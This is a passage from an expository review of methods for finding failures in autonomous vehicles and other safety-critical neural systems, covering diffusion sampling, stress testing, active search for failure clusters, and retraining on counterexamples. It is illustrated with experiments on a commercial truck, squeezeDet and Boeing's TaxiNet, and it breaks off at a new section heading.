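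The algorithm uses the disturbance model only in step 1. Later rounds learn from the generator's own output, and the algorithm never recalculates how likely those sequences are. The generator could therefore drift away from natural disturbances, so Delecki and colleagues compared its failures with 1,000 failures sampled from the disturbance model by Monte Carlo simulation. For a simulated lunar lander with noisy position and angle readings, collecting these samples took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. They ran the same check on an F-16 autopilot that avoids hitting the ground, where a disturbance sequence has 1,200 numbers.

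| System and method | Runs that failed after training | True failures with a generated one nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander, stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 autopilot, diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 autopilot, stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

Stress testing made the lander fail more often but produced almost the same failure each time, which researchers call mode collapse. The lander has two failure modes: constant reading errors make it drift to one side or the other. The F-16's failures seem to form a single group, so its 0.2% reflects a narrow search within one failure mode.

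Simpler generators can also misrepresent how often each type of failure occurs. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, such as one or two bell curves, to the worst samples. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it produced too few failures of two common types and too many of a rare one. The paper's diffusion model matched the failures better, and up to 21.34% of its noise samples led to a collision.

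A stress-testing policy can help estimate a failure rate. Lipkis and Agogino used importance sampling, mixing natural disturbances with disturbances shifted towards the policy's choices. In a simple runway example with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, they estimated it as 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ after 25,000 training runs and 10 million samples. Plain Monte Carlo would need an average of about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure. But if the policy has learned to produce only one failure mode, the estimate can leave out most of the risk from the others.

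### A commercial truck

Most of these demonstrations used simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford and the truck company Torc Robotics tried both methods on a commercial trucking system. In the main simulated scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane, and the adversary adds an error to that vehicle's perceived position at every time step. Under random noise, a simple driver model common in research collided in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial system had no collisions.

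| | Monte Carlo | Stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluation runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-likelihood of the noise | n/a | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | n/a | $0.023 | $0.518 |

The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, so the true collision rate under this noise model is probably below 0.15%, and even 3.1% is at least 20 times as high. The costs per collision exclude training. Including training, stress testing cost about $17 in computing and diffusion sampling about $20. The Monte Carlo runs, which found no collisions, cost $31.

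Stress testing had a much higher collision rate than diffusion sampling, but its collisions were much less likely. The log-likelihoods differ by almost 1,400, which is an enormous gap even if differences in run length explain some of it (the sum stops at the collision). The collisions that diffusion sampling found were about as likely as ordinary random runs. Its collision rate was low, probably in part because this experiment used only 1,000 runs for training, whereas the earlier benchmarks used 50,000 to 100,000 per system.

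The results also depend on the weights in the reward. In short trial runs, raising the penalty α from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96% but lowered the average log-likelihood from −2,124 to −5,360. A tester who reports only the collision rate could therefore make the results look better by accepting less plausible noise.

Warner and colleagues say that stress testing was prone to collapse onto one pattern. A collision required noise that shifted the other vehicle to the left, but the policy first shifted it to the right unnecessarily. Since the noise model is centred on zero, an unnecessary error lowers the likelihood, so the policy can't have found the most likely failure. The pattern carried over to similar scenes. With the merging distance 5 metres longer or shorter, all 100 runs of each version ended in a collision. One possible remedy for the collapse is to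 reward failures that differ from earlier ones.

Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions and ten near misses. The researchers calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each collision. They judged four collisions unavoidable because the required braking exceeded the truck's maximum of 7 metres per second squared. But on average, the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so earlier braking might have prevented some of these collisions. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner. In those cases the truck could have braked in time but had received false positions, so better perception might also have prevented them.

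Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 stress-testing failures to find out what they had in common. This method finds a few basic noise patterns that, added together in different amounts, approximate every recorded sequence. The team clustered the failures into three groups by those amounts and converted the groups back into typical noise sequences. These "eigenfailures" caused collisions in every scenario tested, so they are useful for repeating a test after a repair. However, they leave out a lot of detail, and the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road. The three groups also come from the method that had collapsed, so they are more likely to be variants of one weakness than a full list of the truck's problems.

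### What position noise leaves out

The truck experiment did not run a detector on images or lidar scans. Its noise can shift where a vehicle appears to be, but it cannot make the vehicle disappear, add a false one or change its label. Leaving out missed detections is a serious omission, because one missed detection out of 390 was enough to cause a crash in Sadeghi and colleagues' left-turn scenario.

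Real errors also persist from frame to frame. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper limit that a sensor must meet, and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. At a distance of 50 metres, the model's errors along the road have a standard deviation of 2 metres. Averaged over 100 independent frames, the standard deviation would fall to 0.2 metres, so the average would be 1 metre or more too far away about once in 3.5 million sequences. A badly calibrated sensor could overestimate the distance by 1 metre in every frame. Each error would be small by the model's standard, but together they could be more dangerous than almost anything the model would generate. The argument therefore holds only if there is a limit on how errors persist as well as on their size.

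The noise doesn't depend on fog, glare or partly hidden vehicles either, although these often cause perception errors. Engineers also can't retrain a detector on a list of position errors. They first have to find images or scans that cause those errors. The rain study avoids this step by changing the lidar data before the detector processes it, but then the adversary needs a realistic model of the sensor. Warner and colleagues did not examine the gap between their simulation and reality.

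### Learning from weaker versions

When failures are extremely rare, an adversary may get no useful signal. Warner and colleagues could guide theirs with the distance to the nearest vehicle, but for some systems the only result is pass or fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this problem by learning from earlier versions of the same system, the technique that Corso and colleagues mention in their survey. They tested it on one system that drove a simulated racing car and another that kept a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 attempts, but it had fallen much more often earlier in training.

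During training, the researchers recorded each starting situation, the stage of training and whether the system failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the situation and the stage. To find a failure of the final version, they drew many natural starting situations and ran the system on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, repeating this until the system failed.

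| System | Episodes per failure, random | Episodes per failure, with predictor | Median reduction | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold | 27-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold | 61-fold |

The speed-up in time is smaller because the total time includes 5 minutes to train the driving predictor and 70 minutes to train the humanoid one. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% probability, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

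The technique works if the weaker versions fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g describes how hard situation x is and h describes how weak version θ is. If an early version fails 100 times as often, the predictor gets 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. A wrong h hardly matters, because it changes all predictions by the same factor and leaves their order intact. But if the final version has a weakness that no earlier version had, the predictor will send the search elsewhere. Simply replaying the situations that caused failures in training is even more fragile. For one humanoid controller, none of them caused another fall.

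In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose tests for a target system using results from a related proxy that takes less computing to run. They reduced the proxy's influence where its scores correlated poorly with the target's predicted scores. For a vehicle detection task on KITTI, the proxy was a synthetic copy of the recorded scenes. The correlation was about 0.5, and 24% of the chosen tests revealed a failure, compared with 14% when the extra information came from the surrogate alone. For a driving planner, the correlation in the failure regions was only about 0.15, and the proxy added little. It seems sensible to run some paired tests before relying on a weaker version or a simpler simulator.

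Comparing versions also helps check an update. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel and rewarded their adversary for disturbances that made the new system fail but not the old one. This method finds new weaknesses directly, including ones that a predictor trained on older versions would miss.

### Whether the failures are realistic

One objection to adversarial testing is that an adversary can make almost anything crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Some methods do nothing to rule out such unlikely cases. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) trained a generator on the scene settings that gave an object detector its worst scores, but it drew the original settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so a very unusual camera angle counted as much as an ordinary one.

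The main reply is likelihood weighting. If the disturbance model assigns a very low probability to drivers swerving like that, the adversary gets a higher reward for a more ordinary failure. This works as long as an ordinary failure exists and the search can find it. Any crash, however unlikely, still earns a higher reward than a harmless run, so for a very safe system, even the most likely failure may never happen in practice. Testers should therefore compare its likelihood with that of ordinary runs, as Warner and colleagues did, and not only with that of other failures.

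The adversary's results are also only as good as the disturbance model, which experts write down or estimate from data. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which covers stress testing of systems at sea, still follows this practice. Data are scarcest for rare, large errors. Under a bell curve, an error five standard deviations from the average is about 270,000 times less likely than no error. If a real sensor makes such errors once in a thousand frames, the adversary will avoid the failures that matter most, and its results will look too unlikely to worry about.

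Another defence is to specify which crashes count. *Dynasto* rejects a crash if the other car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the test car from behind. This addresses fault, which likelihood can't settle because dangerous driving by others may be quite common. But the rule also relies on assumptions, such as a reaction time of 0.2 seconds for the automated car. If both cars travel at 90 kilometres an hour, the required gap is therefore only 10 metres. With a reaction time of one second it would be 30 metres, and some of the failures now counted as valid would be classed as the other driver's fault.

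## Finding failure modes that nobody anticipated

An adversary that controls position errors can find only the crashes those errors cause, so it won't reveal that a detector fails to detect people in wheelchairs. Testers most want to learn about failures like this, which they didn't think to look for. Whether a search can find them depends partly on who didn't know about them.

### Unknown to whom?

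The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but produces a washed-out image against a low sun. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers often call hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified "unknown unsafe", and one aim of testing is to identify them.

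"Unknown" has at least three meanings, though, and a different step of the search loop deals with each.

| Unknown to | Example | Step that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A train labelled "bus" with a confidence of 0.999 | Scoring the result against labels or the simulator's record |
| The developers | Cones missed in front of an orange car | Choosing inputs for which nobody wrote a test |
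| Anyone | A condition that nobody has a concept for | Studying the collected failures |

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call confident errors "unknown unknowns" and errors made with low confidence "known unknowns". These terms cover only the first row of the table. A developer may know that a network confuses trains with buses even though the network makes those errors with high confidence.

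Failures that nobody has a concept for are harder to find. A search can still produce them, because changing one setting often changes other things too. For example, changing the time of day moves the shadows, which is how testers of an aircraft-taxiing network found a shadow problem. But the search only returns a list of inputs with bad scores, and someone has to notice what they share. *SafePlanner* (2026) found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests of the planner in Baidu's Apollo driving software, and the researchers then sorted them by hand into 15 root causes. The search records a pass for any behaviour that breaks no written requirement, so sorting the failures by hand won't reveal it.

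### How a search misses a second cluster

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), who test robot-control models, describe failures as sparse and clustered. Clustering helps a search find more failures once it has found one, but it can also keep the search in the same cluster. In the missed-cluster effect, a rule that relies on its surrogate may never test a region that the surrogate wrongly predicts is safe, so the prediction is never corrected.

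Suppose a detector misses pedestrians when the sun is 0 to 10 degrees above the horizon, and again at 38 to 42 degrees, when the bonnet reflects light into the camera. The search varies only the sun's height, from 0 to 60 degrees. It uses the same kernel as the runway search, with s = 1, no noise and a failure threshold of 0. Early tests have found the low-sun failures, and the tests at 30 and 50 degrees both passed with a score of −2. The surrogate's prediction for 40 degrees now depends on the length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

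| Length scale | μ at 40° | σ at 40° | Probability of failure | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | −1.30 | 0.87 | 7% | 0.41 |
| 100° | −1.99 | 0.32 | less than one in a billion | −1.37 |

With a length scale of 100 degrees, the straddle rule will never test at 40 degrees. On the predicted border of the low-sun region, μ is 0, so the straddle score is 1.96σ, which can't be negative and is therefore always higher than the −1.37 at 40 degrees. More tests near that border won't change the prediction at 40 degrees, because with this kernel and a single setting it depends only on the nearest test on each side. Re-estimating ℓ might fix this, but only if the scores elsewhere change sharply enough to produce a shorter estimate.

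Parashar and colleagues also tested their method without its exploration step. In a simulated grasping task scored only as success or failure, this version did about as well as random sampling because it relied on whatever failures the initial tests happened to contain. In driving scenarios, it kept sampling the same failures, much as the truck study's stress-testing policy converged on one pattern.

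### What the remedies cost

**Random exploration** is the simplest remedy. The second cluster fills 4 of the 60 degrees, so 44 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it. If the failure also required a second setting to lie within a particular fifteenth of its range, the same chance would take 673 tests, and with a third such setting about 10,100. Random exploration can require many tests, but it works even when the surrogate is completely wrong.

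**Distance terms** reward inputs far from earlier tests. In the sun example, a distance term would favour 40 degrees, the middle of the gap between 30 and 50 degrees, and that single test would find the second cluster. Parashar and colleagues group the tested inputs into clusters and favour candidates that lie between clusters or far from all of them. They keep those with a high enough predicted failure score, then choose a varied batch. Because this filter relies on predictions, a region that the surrogate and the proxy score as safe can remain untested even if it is far from everything else.

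Their vehicle-detection experiment on KITTI puts numbers on the trade-off.

| Version | Tests that revealed a failure | Tests that revealed a severe failure | Spread of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| No exploration or varied batches | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

The full method found a quarter fewer failures than the version that searched only for failures, but their spread was about 60% higher. It also found more severe failures, though the difference was two percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

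The spread is the average squared distance between pairs of failures. This is a slightly odd measure of variety, because failures split equally between two tight clumps at opposite ends of a range would score three times as high as failures spread evenly along it. Any distance also depends on how testers describe a scene. Waymo's embedding, for example, leaves out light and weather.

A related method doesn't filter out inputs that look safe. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, pick the input with the highest

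β · I(x) + C(x)

Here I(x) is the surrogate's expected information gain from a test at x, and C(x) is the expected increase in the covered part of a target set of outcomes. A test covers every outcome within a chosen distance of its own outcome. The weight β sets how heavily information gain counts, so an input that will probably pass can still be chosen if its result is uncertain enough.

The team tested the method on a YOLO object detector in simulated driving, with three scene settings and two outcome measures. For the smallest and hardest of three target sets, it covered nearly 10% more of the failure region than the best alternative, over four repetitions. It would still have trouble with the sun example at a length scale of 100 degrees, because the surrogate's prediction and its uncertainty estimate are both wrong there.

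**Quality-diversity archives** divide tests into cells according to chosen features and keep the test with the worst result in each cell. New tests are variations on the stored ones. A severe failure can replace only the test in its own cell, so milder failures in other cells stay in the archive.

The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* used a similar map for failures on generated test roads. Its four features were the number of directions the road covers, the road's sharpest curve, the variation in steering angle, and how close the car drives to the lane margins. With ten intervals per feature, such a map has 10,000 cells, and each takes at least one test to fill. Someone also has to choose the features in advance. A glare failure and a rain failure on the same bend could land in the same cell, and an archive that keeps only the worst result would discard one of them.

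**Restarts** run the whole search again from new random tests. If each run has a 20% chance of reaching the second cluster, five independent runs have a 67% chance of reaching it at least once, but they require five times as many tests. Dividing one run's tests among five runs keeps the total the same, but each surrogate then has only a fifth of the data. Each restart also rediscovers the easy failures.

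### Confident errors in unlabelled pools

The difficulty with a pool of recorded images is deciding which ones a person should label. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on images of black dogs and of cats of other colours, so that it learned to tell them apart by colour. They then searched for dogs that it labelled "cat" with confidence above 0.65.

1. **Group the images.** The algorithm puts images together if they have similar visual features and similar confidence, on the theory that the classifier judges them by similar logic.
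2. **Try every group.** A person labels one random image from each.
3. **Pick a group.** The algorithm chooses the group with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for groups with few labels. A confident error earns 0.8 and a correct prediction costs 0.2.
4. **Label another image** from that group and return to step 3, until the person has labelled 20% of the pool.

Labelled images leave the pool, so a group can run out of errors. The algorithm therefore gives old results less weight as the group shrinks. In a group of 100 images, the first result counts about half as much once the person has labelled 50.

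This search came closer to the best possible total reward than choosing images at random, choosing those the model was least confident about, or choosing those least like the training data. In one example, it often sampled the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but rarely sampled the group of white cats, which makes sense because the training data included white cats.

Step 2 requires one label per group and gives some protection against the missed-cluster effect, but not much when errors are thinly spread. If 5% of a group's images are errors, the first label will miss them 95% of the time, and the search then depends on the bonus to return to that group. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't beat random choice if errors are spread evenly across the groups. The experiment also rather favoured the method, because the researchers had created the bias themselves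 and the bias followed a visible feature.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, object that many errors above a 0.65 threshold are no surprise. If a classifier's confidence is accurate, 30% of its predictions at 70% confidence should be wrong. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected:

discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

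Suppose a person labels 50 images that the classifier predicted with 70% confidence and finds 15 errors. That confidence implies 15 errors, so the ratio of errors found to errors expected is 1. If another person labels 50 images predicted with 90% confidence and finds 10 errors where 5 were expected, the ratio is 2. The second search found fewer errors but gave more information about where the classifier is overconfident.

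To find such images, Bennette and colleagues measured how much each one had to change before the classifier's label flipped. Ducoffe and Precioso also used this measure, but Bennette and colleagues compare it with the amount typical for images classified with the same confidence. They call the difference the adversarial distance, and a person labels the images with the lowest values. If an image's label flips unusually easily, the classifier may have based it on something superficial, such as a light background. Computing the distance requires many predictions but no labels or access to the network's internals.

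They tested this on cats and dogs, faces and footwear, with 1,000 repetitions of 50 labels each. On the cats and dogs, the search found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels and more than twice the expected rate after 50. The other methods, including the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, stayed close to the expected rate. The first errors the search found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, so a person looking through them could have guessed the cause. Choosing the images the classifier was least confident about found more errors in total, so it may be preferable if the only aim is to collect training examples.

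*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to other numerical data. The extended method trains a neural network to imitate the classifier and uses that network's gradients to find the alteration. The discovery ratio was about 2 on speech sounds and higher on yeast proteins, where the classifier was very overconfident. It was near 1 on film-related sentences, where the classifier was hardly overconfident. The researchers expect the imitation step to work less well on data with many dimensions.

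The 2020 experiments also suggest that rewarding diversity may not matter in practice, because all the searches, even random choice, labelled images that were about equally spread out. Removing the diversity steps in the KITTI experiment did cut the spread from 0.78 to 0.48, but that was the spread of the failures, measured by the distances between them. The 2020 study measured how well the labelled images covered the pool, in a space derived from raw pixels. Images can be well spread in that space and still reveal only one failure mode. The KITTI search also had a surrogate that could lead it back to the same failures, so rewarding diversity probably matters more for such searches.

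None of these pool searches involved an object detector. Testers could use them to find a detector's wrong labels and phantom objects, but would need another way to find missed objects, because those have no confidence score to rank.

### People as searchers

In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people for finding a model's confident errors. Participants submitted cases they thought the model might get wrong, then saw whether it did. Lakkaraju and colleagues credit this work with the observation that such errors tend to form systematic patterns, and their own grouping step relies on this.

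People can try ideas that appear in no list of settings, such as a cyclist carrying a mirror. But their attention is limited, and paying them per error may encourage them to repeat a trick that works. They are also likely to miss cases that seem too ordinary to try.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaVision, a tool that helps people find groups of images on which a vision model fails. The person types a description of a group, and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a huge web collection. The person marks where the model is wrong, and the next retrieval moves towards similar pictures. When a group seems exhausted, GPT-3 suggests new descriptions. The groups that users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those from automatic error clustering. This is good evidence that people can find coherent failures, but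 it doesn't measure how many groups they missed.

In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that a formula for the failure score often doesn't capture why a test failed. They therefore have an expert, either a human or a language model, evaluate the tests during the search. The surrogate model learns from this feedback, and the acquisition rule selects tests to find varied failures.

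One task used a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. Some of the project's example failures came from the training data and others from the limits of the arm's joints. An ordinary score, such as the block's distance from its target, might be the same for both. Another task tested a YOLO detector in a driving simulator, and its failures came from bad lighting, large distance, or both. Most testers would have guessed both causes, so the driving example is better evidence that expert feedback can separate failure modes than that it can find unexpected ones. An expert who scores only familiar causes could steer the surrogate away from an unfamiliar one.

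### Tests proposed by language models

A language model can suggest far more tests than a group of engineers has time to think of. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives a statistical argument for using this outside knowledge to choose what to test. Checking 1,000 subsets of a dataset for high error rates means running 1,000 hypothesis tests, so at a 5% significance level about 50 subsets will look bad by chance even if the tested model has no real weakness. Correcting for this makes true failures harder to detect. Testing 20 plausible weaknesses proposed by a language model would produce only about one false alarm, so the correction can be much milder, but the 20 may not include the real weakness.

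In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn templates into driving scenarios with conditions such as fog, rain or dusk. The simulator ran each scenario with and without the disturbance, and a second program compared the two runs. In the full version, the programs shared their results, and a coordinator used an archive loosely based on quality-diversity search to choose which scenarios to develop further.

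| Course and version | Failures per 100 scenarios | Failure types found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, with sharing and coordinator | 52 | 3.9 |
| Highway, without | 14 | 3.9 |
| Roundabout, with sharing and coordinator | 52 | 3.8 |
| Roundabout, without | 58 | 3.7 |

On the highway, the full version found almost four times as many failures but no more types. It couldn't have found a new type because the researchers fixed the five categories beforehand: collision, near miss, lane departure, speed violation and perception fault. Every version also used the language model, so the comparison can't show whether the model's proposals were better than random ones. The simulator had no cameras or detector. It represented fog and rain as errors in the positions and speeds passed to a simple driving program, so failures caused by how fog looks could not appear.

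It therefore remains unclear whether language models propose new failures or recall known ones, but for many testers the difference hardly matters. If a model's training data described overturned lorries blocking motorways, and the model suggests one to a team that never tested for it, the developers learn of a failure they didn't know about. A language model could also combine familiar conditions in a way that nobody has tried. A simulator can check either kind of suggestion, recalled or invented.

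A proposal in words can only name conditions that words can describe, and a fixed list of failure categories will hide anything outside it. These limits matter more for failures that nobody has a concept for. One way to test for novelty would be to take failures that engineers first discovered after a language model's training data ends and count how many the model proposes without being told about them.

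## Retraining on the failures that were found

Once testers have a collection of failures, engineers usually add them to the training data and train the network again. The idea is that the network fails on these inputs because its training data contained too few like them, so adding more, with correct labels, should fix the problem. This relies on four assumptions:

- The labels of the added inputs are right.
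- The network improves on the whole failure mode, and not just on the added inputs.
- Nothing else gets worse.
- Training data can contain far more of these inputs than occur in use without doing harm.

Retraining on failures has produced some large improvements, but each of these assumptions has proved wrong in at least one experiment.

### New pictures that the detector gets wrong

Engineers have long enlarged training sets by data augmentation, which adds cropped, mirrored or blurred copies of existing images. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proposed adding only new images that the network gets wrong. They tried this on squeezeDet, a neural network that detects cars, using artificial road scenes.

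A generator built each picture from 14 numbers. One number selected a background from 35 roads, three selected car models from a set of 36, six set the sideways position and distance of up to three cars, and four set the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The generator pasted photographs of the cars onto the road at the right scale. Because these numbers determined where each car went, nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

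The team trained the detector on 1,500 random pictures, and it scored 0.98 for both precision and recall on another 750. They then used each of four sampling methods to collect 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the training data and kept the other half for testing. A counterexample was a picture on which the detector's precision or recall was below 0.75. The table shows the scores on an equal mix of counterexamples from all four methods.

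| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| Counterexamples, random sampling | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| Counterexamples, evenly spaced sampling | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| Counterexamples, random but kept apart | 0.767 | 0.882 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 0.784 | 0.787 |

Retraining on random counterexamples raised the detector's precision by 13 points and recall by 12, about twice the gains from ordinary augmentation. Retraining on counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling, which concentrates on settings that have already produced failures, raised precision by 14 points but recall by only 2. The detector reported fewer phantom cars but missed nearly as many real ones as before.

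The comparison with ordinary augmentation isn't quite fair, because ordinary augmentation altered existing pictures while the counterexamples were new scenes. Dreossi and colleagues did not test adding 750 new scenes regardless of whether the detector failed on them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing failures and how much from having more scenes.

### Error tables

The team also recorded every counterexample in an error table like the one in VerifAI. The table lists the generator's settings and properties derived from them, such as a car's colour or whether it faces the camera. Engineers can use it to look for an explanation of the failures or to decide where to search next.

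For settings without a natural order, such as the car model, the analysis finds the combinations that occur most often. In one set of 500 counterexamples, a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. The researchers concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. This is a useful hypothesis, but 13 pictures are 2.6% of the failures, and a table of failures doesn't show how often the same combination occurs among pictures that pass.

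For ordered settings, such as brightness, the team used principal component analysis. In another set of counterexamples, the main component had a value of 0.77 for a car's sideways position and 0.44 for brightness. These numbers are hard to interpret. A large value means that the failures vary a lot along that setting, but they would also be expected to do so if the setting made no difference. The paper uses both interpretations in different places.

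Still, the table was useful for finding more failures. The most common cars in it had unusual shapes or colours, such as a yellow Corvette, and the most common backgrounds were cluttered, such as an indoor car park. The researchers restricted the generator to settings identified from the table and drew 10,000 pictures. They found 329 failures, compared with 103 for random sampling.

However, evenly spaced sampling, which ignores earlier results, found 287, so guidance from the error table found only 15% more failures than the best unguided method. The threefold difference between evenly spaced and random sampling is strange, because both should visit each part of the input space roughly in proportion to its size, and with 10,000 pictures chance can't explain a gap that large. In another experiment in the same paper, random sampling was faster, taking 30 seconds per counterexample compared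 with 92 for evenly spaced sampling.

The retraining results are the better argument for error tables. Adding 250 pictures chosen with the table's help gave a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 0.881 on the mixed test set, practically the same as adding 750 random counterexamples.

### Three rounds and an abandoned fourth

Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the cycle of random sampling and retraining. In each round they tried adding four different amounts of counterexamples, from 8% to 50% of the size of the original training set, and used the best resulting detector in the next round.

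Collecting the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The team stopped a fourth round after more than 50 hours. They call the growing difficulty "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance". Because the pictures were random, the longer searches are decent evidence that failures became rarer among the pictures this generator can make. If each round collected the same number of counterexamples, the failure rate fell by about three quarters between the first round and the third.

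The scores on earlier counterexamples were less reassuring. This table gives the precision of each round's best detector and of all four third-round detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary test set | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.696 | | |
| After round 1 | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.592 | |
| After round 2 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.531 |
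| After round 3, 8% added | 0.989 | 0.711 | 0.773 | 0.758 |
| After round 3, 17% added | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.879 |
| After round 3, 35% added | 0.983 | 0.727 | 0.809 | 0.770 |
| After round 3, 50% added | 0.991 | 0.751 | 0.789 | 0.790 |

All four detectors from the third round did worse on the first round's failures than the best detector from the second round. With 8% counterexamples added, precision fell from 0.865 to 0.711, only slightly better than before any retraining, even though the earlier counterexamples were still in the training data. Adding more counterexamples didn't reliably help, since 17% gave much better results than 35% or 50%.

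None of this was visible on the ordinary test set, where precision stayed between 0.983 and 0.997. Engineers therefore need to keep the failures from every round and test each new network on all of them.

### TaxiNet, from search to repair

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) compares adding failures to the training data with adding ordinary new images, which the car study did not do. The system is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller then steers the plane using these estimates.

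The researchers used a Scenic program and a flight simulator to vary six parameters: the plane's two starting coordinates, its heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The plane could start up to 8 metres to the side and up to 30 degrees off course. It had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and the plane left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

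To find out why, the researchers plotted the results against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, probably because of the dim light. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. At 2 in the afternoon, it did worse under a clear sky than under dark clouds, which was harder to explain because the runway was bright and easy to see.

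The team noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the images shortly after noon and moves across them during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, so the team ran new tests under a clear sky, varying only the time of day, and then repeated them with shadows switched off in the simulator. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows, which confirmed that the shadow was a cause.

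They also reran counterexamples with the controller using the plane's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The controller passed every one, so the fault was in the network.

For the repair, they trained new networks from scratch on training sets of the same size as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
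| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spaced conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from a broader training set that didn't target any failure. It even removed the problems with clouds and the time of day. The search was still useful because it showed that the intersection remained a problem and that the training set needed more images of it.

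The network trained with extra intersection images did better at the intersection, but the plane still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, this network did worse than the other two new ones. Its training set was no larger, so the extra images replaced others, and the share of images from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 metres fell from 40% to 10%.

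In a separate test, the researchers started with the 82% network, added 20% more images to its training set and continued training. One group of added images came from a distribution that a cross-entropy search had shifted towards failures. About 79% of that distribution lay between 1,400 and 1,600 metres.

| Added images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Random conditions | 85% |
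| Learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Runway intersection only | 73% |

Here, adding failures was worse than adding ordinary images, and adding only intersection images made the network much worse than before. The added images raised the share taken between 1,350 and 1,550 metres from 10% to 25%, but this can't be the whole explanation, because that stretch also made up 25% of the training set for the 86% network. The two networks also differed in the rest of their training data, and one trained from scratch while the other continued from an earlier state. The paper gives only one success rate per recipe, so some of the difference may also be chance variation in training.

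According to the paper, a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

### Repairs that cause other failures

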